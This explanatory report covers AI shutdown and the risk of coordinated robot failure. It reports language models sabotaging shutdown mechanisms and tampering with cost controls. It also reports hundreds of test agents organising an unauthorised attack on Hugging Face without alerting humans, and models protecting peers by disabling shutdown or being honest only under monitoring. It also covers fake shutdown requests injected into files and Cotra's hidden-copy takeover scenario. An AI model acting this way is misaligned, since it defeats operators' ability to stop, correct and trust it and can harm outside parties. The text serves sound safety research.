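Waiting is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Its advantage over the next best choice is 6 − 2 = 4, which measures the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. The robot benefits from waiting because it learns from the person's decision, which it could not do if the switch went off at random.

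Now suppose the robot is certain the action is worth +10, and the person errs a fifth of the time. Acting yields 10 and waiting yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. The original, uncertain robot would still wait for the same person, because it expects 4 from waiting and 2 from acting. The 4 is the expected gain from good actions the person allows (0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8) minus the expected loss from bad actions the person fails to stop (0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8).

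These numbers follow a simple rule when the stakes are equal on both sides. If the robot puts the probability of a good action at *p*, with *p* at least one half, and the person errs with probability *e*, then

value of waiting = 10*p* − 10*e*, and value of acting = 20*p* − 10

so waiting is better as long as *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In words, the robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 60% sure can tolerate a person who errs up to 40% of the time, and one that is 99% sure can tolerate hardly any error.

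A robot is sometimes right to ignore an attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is very confident and mistaken is dangerous, because it will ignore a competent adult in the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

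An AI may avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person if the two see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. The person's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI assistant has code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

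| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best rule is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which averages (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. A perfectly helpful assistant therefore bypasses her half the time. It wouldn't need to if it could tell her everything it had seen. But Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person only some more information, or letting the assistant send a limited message, can make the assistant defer less. A warehouse robot whose cameras see round a corner that its operator can't see round is in a similar position.

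The original paper also considers an assistant that can get the person's information another way. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), such an assistant may prefer to disable the switch, then learn what it needs before deciding.

A more basic limit is that the game assumes the robot wants to serve the person's interests, even if it is wrong about what they are. When goals diverge, that assumption fails. A robot that values crates per hour for their own sake would gain nothing from learning that its operator wants it off, because it isn't trying to satisfy her wishes. So the game describes a design worth aiming for, but gives no reassurance about a robot whose training has given it other goals. Existing vision-language-action models also have no explicit estimate of how likely they are to be wrong about what the operator values, and that estimate is what makes the robot in the game safe.

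### Experiments on shutdown

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in 2026 by the US research group Palisade Research, reports the most direct test on a physical machine. A language model had the task of patrolling a room with a robot dog. It received images from the dog's camera and sent the dog movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at the model's next action.

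When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this rarer but didn't eliminate it in the simulated trials. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. In the interference Palisade describes, the model changed the robot's software, and the dog didn't stand in front of the button or push anyone. The design also gave the model one more action between the press and the shutdown, which a switch that immediately cuts power to the motors would not do.

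Palisade's earlier experiments took place entirely in software, on a much larger scale. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. The models had to solve a series of simple problems and learned partway through that the machine was about to shut down. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

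The models differed greatly, and so did the effect of the wording. A clearer and stronger instruction to allow shutdown generally made models more likely to comply. Unexpectedly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for robot makers, who would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

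Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that these results reveal confusion about instructions more than a wish to survive. The team rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied what the model was told. They used a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting anything other than going straight on to the shutdown as non-compliance, including harmless delays such as looking at a file. Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs.

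| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown if it comes | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original wording, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied fully under the clarified instructions, over 500 runs each. When Gemini failed to comply under the weaker instruction, its written reasoning always concerned finishing the task or saving its work. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The last row of the table is the best evidence against a drive to survive, because a model with such a drive would have had as much reason to resist shutdown after the task as during it.

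A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. The commenter argued that the model had followed that reasoning but gave explicit instructions more weight, and that nobody can write an explicit instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another participant thought the experiment was evidence only that a model may resist shutdown because it has to keep running to finish this task, and not that it has learned in training to preserve itself in general.

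The two largely agree about what happened. The narrower kind of resistance is much easier to fix, but it is still dangerous for a robot's operator, because a guard robot that won't let anyone end its patrol can hurt people even if it isn't trying to preserve itself. The Google DeepMind team regarded the results as a sign of accident risk and did not claim that its wording would work in every setting.

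It is less certain how well clearer instructions prevent resistance. Palisade still saw some resistance after clarifying its wording, and the Google DeepMind team found Palisade's clarified wording less effective than its own in its version of the experiment. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted more often when told they would never run again, whereas the threat of replacement made no difference in the Google DeepMind tests. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which offers courses in AI safety, repeated Palisade's experiment on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's. A hundred runs without resistance can't rule out a rate of 2% or 3%, which would matter a great deal across ten thousand robots.

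Newer models comply with shutdown requests more often, at least when they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests at various points in recordings of AI agents working on programming and computer tasks. The 63,000 tests used six kinds of request, from a plain order to stop to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. The models could use a tool to verify that a request carried the trusted operator's signature. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task.

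Most of the models complied less often without the signature check. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. In this test, stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Did not comply, with check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
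| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These figures are for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2. In general, the models that most readily obeyed unverified requests were also the easiest to stop with a fake request. This is the software version of Singer's worry that an enemy can also use a robot's off switch. Refusing to stop can therefore be a sensible response to a suspicious message. On these tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant replies gave suspicion as the reason, although few of those models had used the check.

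In recordings of real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. Kimi K3 verified one such request but postponed complying because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. It also treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to work faster. In most cases of non-compliance on the programming tasks, the model simply kept working. Biyani and colleagues count this the same as an outright refusal, so their rates can't be compared with Palisade's, which measure sabotage. They also caution that a model's stated reason may not be its actual motive.

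Avoiding shutdown is only one instrumental goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a model had to save a long computation that was about to be cut off to control costs. It could export its work and ask for an extension, or tamper with the cost controls. Models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, leaving only the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing how critical the task was had no comparable effect.

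Jammed doors and pallets left in aisles will often block a robot's permitted route. The result suggests that makers should test how the robot responds to such obstacles, and that testing it with dramatic stories about its survival may be less useful.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and self-preservation as "weakly plausible" in each case, a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the reviewers had chosen studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They also think a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours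 may be impossible to run responsibly. *Institutional AI* cites an earlier review that found many cases of systems exploiting badly specified rewards but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. That review's explanation, that the systems were probably not sophisticated enough yet, may be true but would be hard to disprove.

### Which part of a robot could hold such an aim

To resist its operator for the sake of a later result, a robot has to predict how the operator's current action will affect that result, then choose a way to prevent that effect. In a robot with two levels, the planner is much more likely to do this, because it follows the whole job and has learned from human writing what a shutdown button is. All the shutdown experiments above tested language models of this general type. In the robot-dog trials, the language model chose to interfere, and nothing suggests that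 the dog's leg controllers played any part in the choice.

A movement policy trained to imitate recordings receives only the current subtask, and its training takes no account of what happens an hour later. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) suggests that some of these policies may blend stored movements triggered by the camera image, rather than combine the instruction with the scene as their designers assume. Such a policy can reliably repeat a harmful movement, such as swinging an arm through a space where people now stand. But if somebody blocks the arm in an unfamiliar way, the policy cannot work out another way to reach the same result.

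Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction because it rewards a policy for outcomes rather than for matching recordings. The warehouse robot that guarded its button had a policy trained this way. If the rewarded episodes last long enough and include people pressing the button, a movement policy could learn to prevent the presses without any planner. It would probably learn the specific trick that worked in training, so it might fail if the button were moved, as the CoinRun agent failed when the coin was moved. Models that use a single network for everything remove the distinction altogether and leave no written plan for an operator to read.

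In the experiments, resistance to shutdown lasted about as long as the task. Gemini did not resist once it had submitted its answers. This is less reassuring for robots than for a program that solves a few sums, because owners give robots jobs that never finish. Neither "Patrol this room" nor the warehouse scheduler's order to keep the floor clear has a last step. A planner with such an order would have a reason to stay on for as long as the order stood, even if it had no other goal.

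An aim that outlasted the order would have to be stored in either the planner's notes or the trained network itself. In one test by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a model working through support tickets could leave hidden notes for its future sessions instead of using the approved handover queue. Operators can search for such notes and delete them. Something like emergent misalignment would instead put the aim in the network, as a tendency that returned each time the planner started up, even with no memory of earlier jobs. Wiping one robot's files would not remove it, and every other robot whose planner ran on the same network would have it too.

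## Why many robots would act together

A mass attack needs many robots to act within the same period, and robots whose planners share a hostile aim won't necessarily do so. If one robot attacked somebody in March and another would not have attacked until June, the operators could use the months between to find the fault and retrain the rest.

Many robots can act together because of a shared failure or a joint decision. A shared failure occurs when one cause affects all of them, even if they don't communicate. Robots make a joint decision when each one's action depends on what the others do or are likely to do. Cutting the links between robots would hinder a joint decision, but it wouldn't help if they had all already installed a bad update.

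### Failing together

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing dangerously on any given day. On average, one robot fails each day. If the failures are independent, five or more happen on the same day about once in nine months, and the probability of a hundred or more on the same day is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, which is small enough to ignore.

Suppose each robot has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, and 5% of that risk comes from a cause that strikes the whole fleet at once, such as a faulty update. The daily probability of this common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, so the whole fleet fails about once every 20,000 days, or 55 years. In a country with 100 such fleets whose shared causes are independent of each other, one entire fleet fails about every 200 days.

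| | All failures independent | 5% of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day in one fleet | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a fleet fails as a whole in its first year | Practically zero | 1.8% |
| Time between whole-fleet failures, one fleet | Practically never | 55 years |
| Time between whole-fleet failures, 100 fleets | Practically never | 200 days |

An owner who tracks only the average number of failures cannot tell the two fleets apart. A year without a fleet-wide failure is also weak evidence of safety, because even the fleet with the shared cause has a 98% chance of such a year. Reliability engineers call the shared portion of the risk the beta factor and estimate it from long experience with similar equipment. General-purpose robots have no such record, so the 5% is only an illustration. If the shared portion were 1%, one of the 100 fleets would still fail as a whole about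 every 1,000 days.

Many shared failures would only make robots stop, which is a nuisance rather than an attack. The arithmetic also covers only chance failures, whereas an attacker who knows about a shared flaw can choose when to trigger it.

Robots that run the same trained network share its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, reports from earlier work that when many institutions use one model, their errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Robots usually face different scenes, so their mistakes happen at different times. But suppose a warehouse chain trained its robots among workers in yellow vests, then switched every site to orange vests on the same Monday. A fault that had been harmless for years could appear at all the sites that morning.

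In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how automated systems across society could stop cooperating at the same time. He thinks training may produce some systems that seek influence, and that these will behave well as long as good behaviour is the best way to keep it. Meanwhile, people hand over more and more work to automated systems, until society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them fail at once. At that point, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath of a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate.

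He thinks the breakdown would probably begin during a crisis such as a war, cyberattack or natural disaster. A few systems go wrong, which moves conditions further from anything the others were trained on, so more of them fail. The systems don't need to plan this together, because each can treat the crisis as its signal to act.

How far a failure spreads depends heavily on how strongly each failing robot disturbs others. In a simple model where each failing robot causes *r* others to fail on average, and *r* is below 1, a single failure leads to about 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) failures in total. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until no working robots are left. Christiano's essay argues from incentives and doesn't estimate *r*, so it can't show how close any real population of robots is to that point.

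### Why human revolts are hard to start

People who hate their rulers often don't rebel, even when they greatly outnumber them. Gordon Tullock's *The Paradox of Revolution* (1971) explains why. If a revolution succeeds, everyone benefits from the better government, including those who stayed at home. One extra rebel hardly changes the chance of success but personally risks prison or death.

Suppose a better government is worth 100,000 units to someone, and her joining raises the chance of success by one in a million. Her expected benefit from that increase is 0.1 units. If joining also brings a 5% chance of a punishment she counts as a loss of 10,000 units, her expected loss is 500. She therefore stays home, as does everyone else who makes the same calculation. Tullock concluded that private rewards, such as a post in the new government, explain participation better than the public benefit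 does.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied a different obstacle in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he will join. In one example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and soon all 100 are rioting.

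Granovetter then changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person breaks a window, but nobody now has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper might report a mob in one case and a lone vandal in the other. An observer who knew the average level of anger in each crowd could not have predicted which would riot.

### What changes for copies of one model

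Several of these obstacles shrink or disappear if the potential rebels are copies of one model.

| Obstacle for people | What happens to it among copies |
|---|---|
| Each gains by leaving the risk to others | Disappears if all the copies value the same result, whoever achieves it |
| Nobody knows who else would join | Shrinks, because a copy can take its own response as a guide to the others' |
| Planning needs contact, which informers can expose | Disappears if a shared trigger, such as a date, sets them all off |
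| People have different thresholds | Mostly disappears, so the result tends towards all or none |
| Fear of death or prison | Depends on what the copies' goal makes of being switched off |

The first row depends on how the makers wrote the reward. If each warehouse robot earns reward for every crate moved in the building, whichever robot moved it, a robot loses little by being scrapped as long as the others carry on. But robots that earn reward only for the crates they move themselves compete for the same aisles, and Tullock's problem again applies in full.

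The copies' actions are also linked, because copies that receive the same input will mostly produce the same output. In effect, a million of them would all join or all stay out, and no copy would have to work this out for it to happen. Tullock's rebel, by contrast, can treat her own choice as one in a million because the other 999,999 people will make up their own minds.

If 1,000 identical robots all have a threshold of 0, they all start at once, and retraining one still leaves 999 that would act. If they all have a threshold of 10, none starts on its own, but ten hijacked or malfunctioning robots could set off the other 990. Because the robots are identical, operators can also raise every threshold at once by deploying one corrected model.

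Real copies would behave less uniformly than this. Each robot has its own camera images, instructions and stored notes, and many models choose partly at random among possible outputs. A robot folding towels in a quiet flat and one blocked by a crowd on a loading dock run the same network in different situations.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents, most of them copies of one model, organised themselves without permission. An agent here is a program in which a language model works on a task by issuing computer commands. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of the agents communicated on a message board they had set up, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

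The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Each agent was supposed to work alone. It had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one left a request for help where others could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

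The agents had much in common before they communicated. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, and many were stuck on the same kind of broken task.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief about how their work would be scored. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's set-up had no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

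#### How the agents divided the work

The agent that founded the board was running short of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to different parts of it.

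This organisation worked unevenly. The agents invented rules such as HOLD, which asked others to leave something alone, and VETO, which blocked a proposal. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking signatures. One agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

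Tullock's theory predicts that agents would have left the dangerous work to others. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, and the results would help only the other agents. Agents still volunteered, and some crashed or ended their own runs. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

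Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, but one decision they describe fits Tullock's reasoning. The agent that first proposed planting scripts to report on the scorer prepared one itself, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it calculated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Many of the volunteers had less to lose, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of selflessness than the agents' word "sacrifice" suggests.

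#### Why they joined

On the morning of 11 July, an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, but the agents had also just learned that the attack could work, which could also explain the rise. One agent cited both its peers and its own predicament in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

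The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons written down by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
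| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of the 700 agents in the attack wanted something that would help with their own test, and the board made it easier to pursue that together. Only about a fifth of them gave helping the group as a reason for joining, though it was a common theme in their reasoning elsewhere, so the attack doesn't show that they were united by loyalty to one another.

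Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Besides spreading misconduct through the board, agents on rare occasions used it to restrain one another. When one agent asked there whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first obeyed.

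A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. In the examples the investigators describe, agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and they did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. One informer can be enough to end a human conspiracy of 1,200, so this is perhaps the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes that some robots would report the others.

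#### How far to trust the account

The investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, for most of the reading. The model made errors that they were slow to catch, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them deliberately, though they found no case of this. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

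Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the table of reasons closely. Their analysis covers only agents that had used the message board, so the 90% participation rate does not apply to the tens of thousands that never found it. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they were aware that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

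It is unclear what made the agents cooperative. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. If so, the agents learned to collaborate as intended, but also did it where nobody wanted them to. They would not have needed a wish of their own to band together.

### From software agents to robots

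A robot's planner is usually a language model, and it could accept a request from another planner as readily as these agents accepted assignments. Robots in one fleet are often already connected through an approved channel, such as a shared scheduler or cloud service that assigns their destinations. Makers also want robots to cooperate, and a robot trained to help any other robot that asks may help with something it shouldn't. The incident makes joint action by planners much more plausible than it was before July 2026.

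Having bodies makes it harder for robots to cooperate than for software agents. A software agent that discovers a working attack can post the program, and hundreds of others can run it within minutes from anywhere. A robot that discovers how to force a door can share the method, but only robots with suitable arms and a similar door nearby can use it. Software agents can also keep trying after thousands of failed attempts, while a robot that fails to overpower a guard has probably damaged itself and alerted people in the building.

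*Colosseum* (2026), which describes a method for auditing groups of AI agents for collusion, gives three reasons why a group may fail to achieve its secret aim: its members coordinate badly, the actions it needs are impossible, or somebody has taken measures against collusion. Having physical bodies makes the first two problems more likely for robots. The low-level policies that move a robot's limbs can't read a message board, so every joint plan would have to pass through the robots' planners.

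The agents' motives are the weakest part of the comparison. They were trying to pass a test, and none of the behaviour in the report involved physical harm to anyone. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents also shared a problem that each could solve with the same information, whereas a robot making beds in one city gains nothing if a robot in another city escapes its operator, unless the two share a goal beyond their own jobs.

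If a group of software agents like this one hijacked the robots, only the agents, not the robots, would need to work together. Such agents have already shown that they can cooperate.

#### Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay that the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was comparing it with the best-known misconduct by AI agents six months earlier, which had involved single agents altering tests or looking up answers.

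Cotra describes a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Agents set up a group of hidden copies that keeps running without permission, and they weaken the systems meant to detect it. They draw in newer, more capable models, while the company hands more of its work over to them. Eventually governments and armies depend on these AI systems too, and the group can seize physical power. Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step, setting up the hidden group, within six months.

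One reader listed possible ways to take over, including a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the hidden group. That seems to be the right reading, and it answers the objection about timing. A third doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, because the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish a task and found that messages and concealment helped.

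That last point is compatible with most of what Cotra says, since a group trying too hard to finish a task can still do enormous damage. A larger weakness is that "halfway" implies that the full distance is known. Agents went from cheating alone to cheating in groups of hundreds, which is a long step towards joint action but a much shorter one towards gaining force or lasting without people. The essay gives little detail about how the group would do either. Axios reports that OpenAI, at least, treated the incident as serious and slowed work on its most advanced models afterwards.

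### Protecting other machines

Joint action would be easier if AI systems tended to protect one another from their operators. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight language models for this tendency. A model acting as a critic had to assess another model's work or manage that model's files. The researchers designed the task so that doing it honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. The critic learned about its past dealings with the other model but was not told to protect it.

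All eight models tested sometimes protected another AI model. They raised its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they expected monitoring, or copied the other model's files to a different server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had had good past dealings with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

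Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when it knew of another model, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials, compared with 1% when it did not know of one. The instructions in earlier shutdown experiments had often stressed finishing the task, but Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team's instructions did not.

The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute who was not involved in the study, found the idea of solidarity between models too anthropomorphic, according to *AI models deceive protect their own kind*. Song said her team did not know why the models behaved as they did. The study's possible explanations include role-playing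 and imitation of patterns in human writing.

The best reason to doubt solidarity among models comes from a replication. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. The models again tended to protect the peer, usually more so when past relations had been good, but the rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran that model.

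The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. Across the four models tested, the models were not significantly more or less protective of the human than of the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among machines, though a modest difference could have gone unnoticed with samples of this size. Some of the models may simply be reluctant to get anyone dismissed or deleted.

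A model that judges other models too leniently is a problem for a robot's operator, whatever the reason. If one model checks another's plans, as in the PROTEA defence, it might approve a dangerous plan to save the planner from replacement. But protecting another model in this way is far from joining it in an attack. A checker that protects both humans and machines might refuse to help a robot hurt somebody for the same reason that it refuses to help shut one down, though neither study tested this.

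### Whether different models would help

The obvious defence against joint action is to avoid giving every robot the same mind. In *R.U.R.*, Domin plans "National Robots" that would hate one another, but diversity can help without hatred, as long as no single flaw, trigger or mistake affects every robot.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each make of robot, independent of the other makes. The table compares a country where all robots are the same make with one where they are split equally among ten makes.

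| Robots the attacker can reach | One make | Ten makes |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth | 10% | 65% |
| At least half | 10% | 0.16% |
| All | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Software diversity makes small attacks more likely and very large ones far less likely, and it does the same for accidents. In the earlier example, the country loses one of its 100 fleets, or 1,000 robots, every 200 days. If all the fleets ran the same software and shared a single cause of failure, it would instead lose all 100,000 robots at once every 55 years. The average number of robot failures is the same in both cases, but a country can probably cope much better with losing one fleet at a time.

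Buyers may not choose a diverse mix of robots on their own. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied organisations that screen applicants for jobs or loans. They proved that when all of them adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each organisation alone. This can happen without any unexpected shock. Similarly, a firm that buys the safest robot on the market may make the right choice for its own warehouse while adding to a risk that everyone shares.

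A maker can sometimes use different models across its robots without accepting a worse one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks allow several equally accurate models whose predictions differ on individual cases. A maker could train two such networks and give each to half its robots, so that a scene that causes an error in one network might not cause an error in the other.

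Establishing how different two models are is harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) cites studies finding that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers. It shows that any claim that models agree too much depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. Two robots that both stop for a child agree because stopping is correct. A safety test should therefore count how often robots make the same dangerous mistake, and watching them do ordinary chores will reveal little about that.

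Robots of different makes may also share a part. Ten companies can adapt the same freely available model, rent the same cloud service or buy the same motor controller. If an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in the shared part, the chance of the attacker reaching every robot is also about 2%, and the figure of one in 10 billion for makes with no shared part no longer applies.

Separate networks protect least against persuasion. A hidden trigger word works only on models trained to respond to it, but any planner that understands language can read a request for help. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Hugging Face attack alongside the unreleased model, so the agents involved did not have to be identical. Both models came from OpenAI, so the attack does not show how well agents from rival companies would have worked together.

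Market shares matter more than the number of makes. If one make has 91% of a country's robots and nine others have 1% each, the country has ten makes, but the effective number is about 1.2. This is a standard measure of concentration, calculated by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares.

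## How much force robots have, and how long they could last without people

In the third quarter of 2026, the humanoid robot market was about as concentrated as if five equal-sized makers had shared it. AgiBot had 28.8% of shipments, Unitree 26.1%, UBTECH 19.8% and two smaller firms about 5% each, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research reported by ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. One flaw in AgiBot's software could therefore affect more than a quarter of the new machines. The harm it could do would depend on how many machines that is, how strong they are and how long they can keep running without people looking after them.

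### Counting the machines

The strongest common robots are the arms that weld, lift and assemble in factories. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), puts the number in operation in 2025 at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The total grew by 9%, or about 410,000, while factories installed more than 600,000, so nearly 200,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count. People have to build about that many each year to keep the number steady.

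Even in factories, people greatly outnumber robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 factory employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, at about one for every nine.

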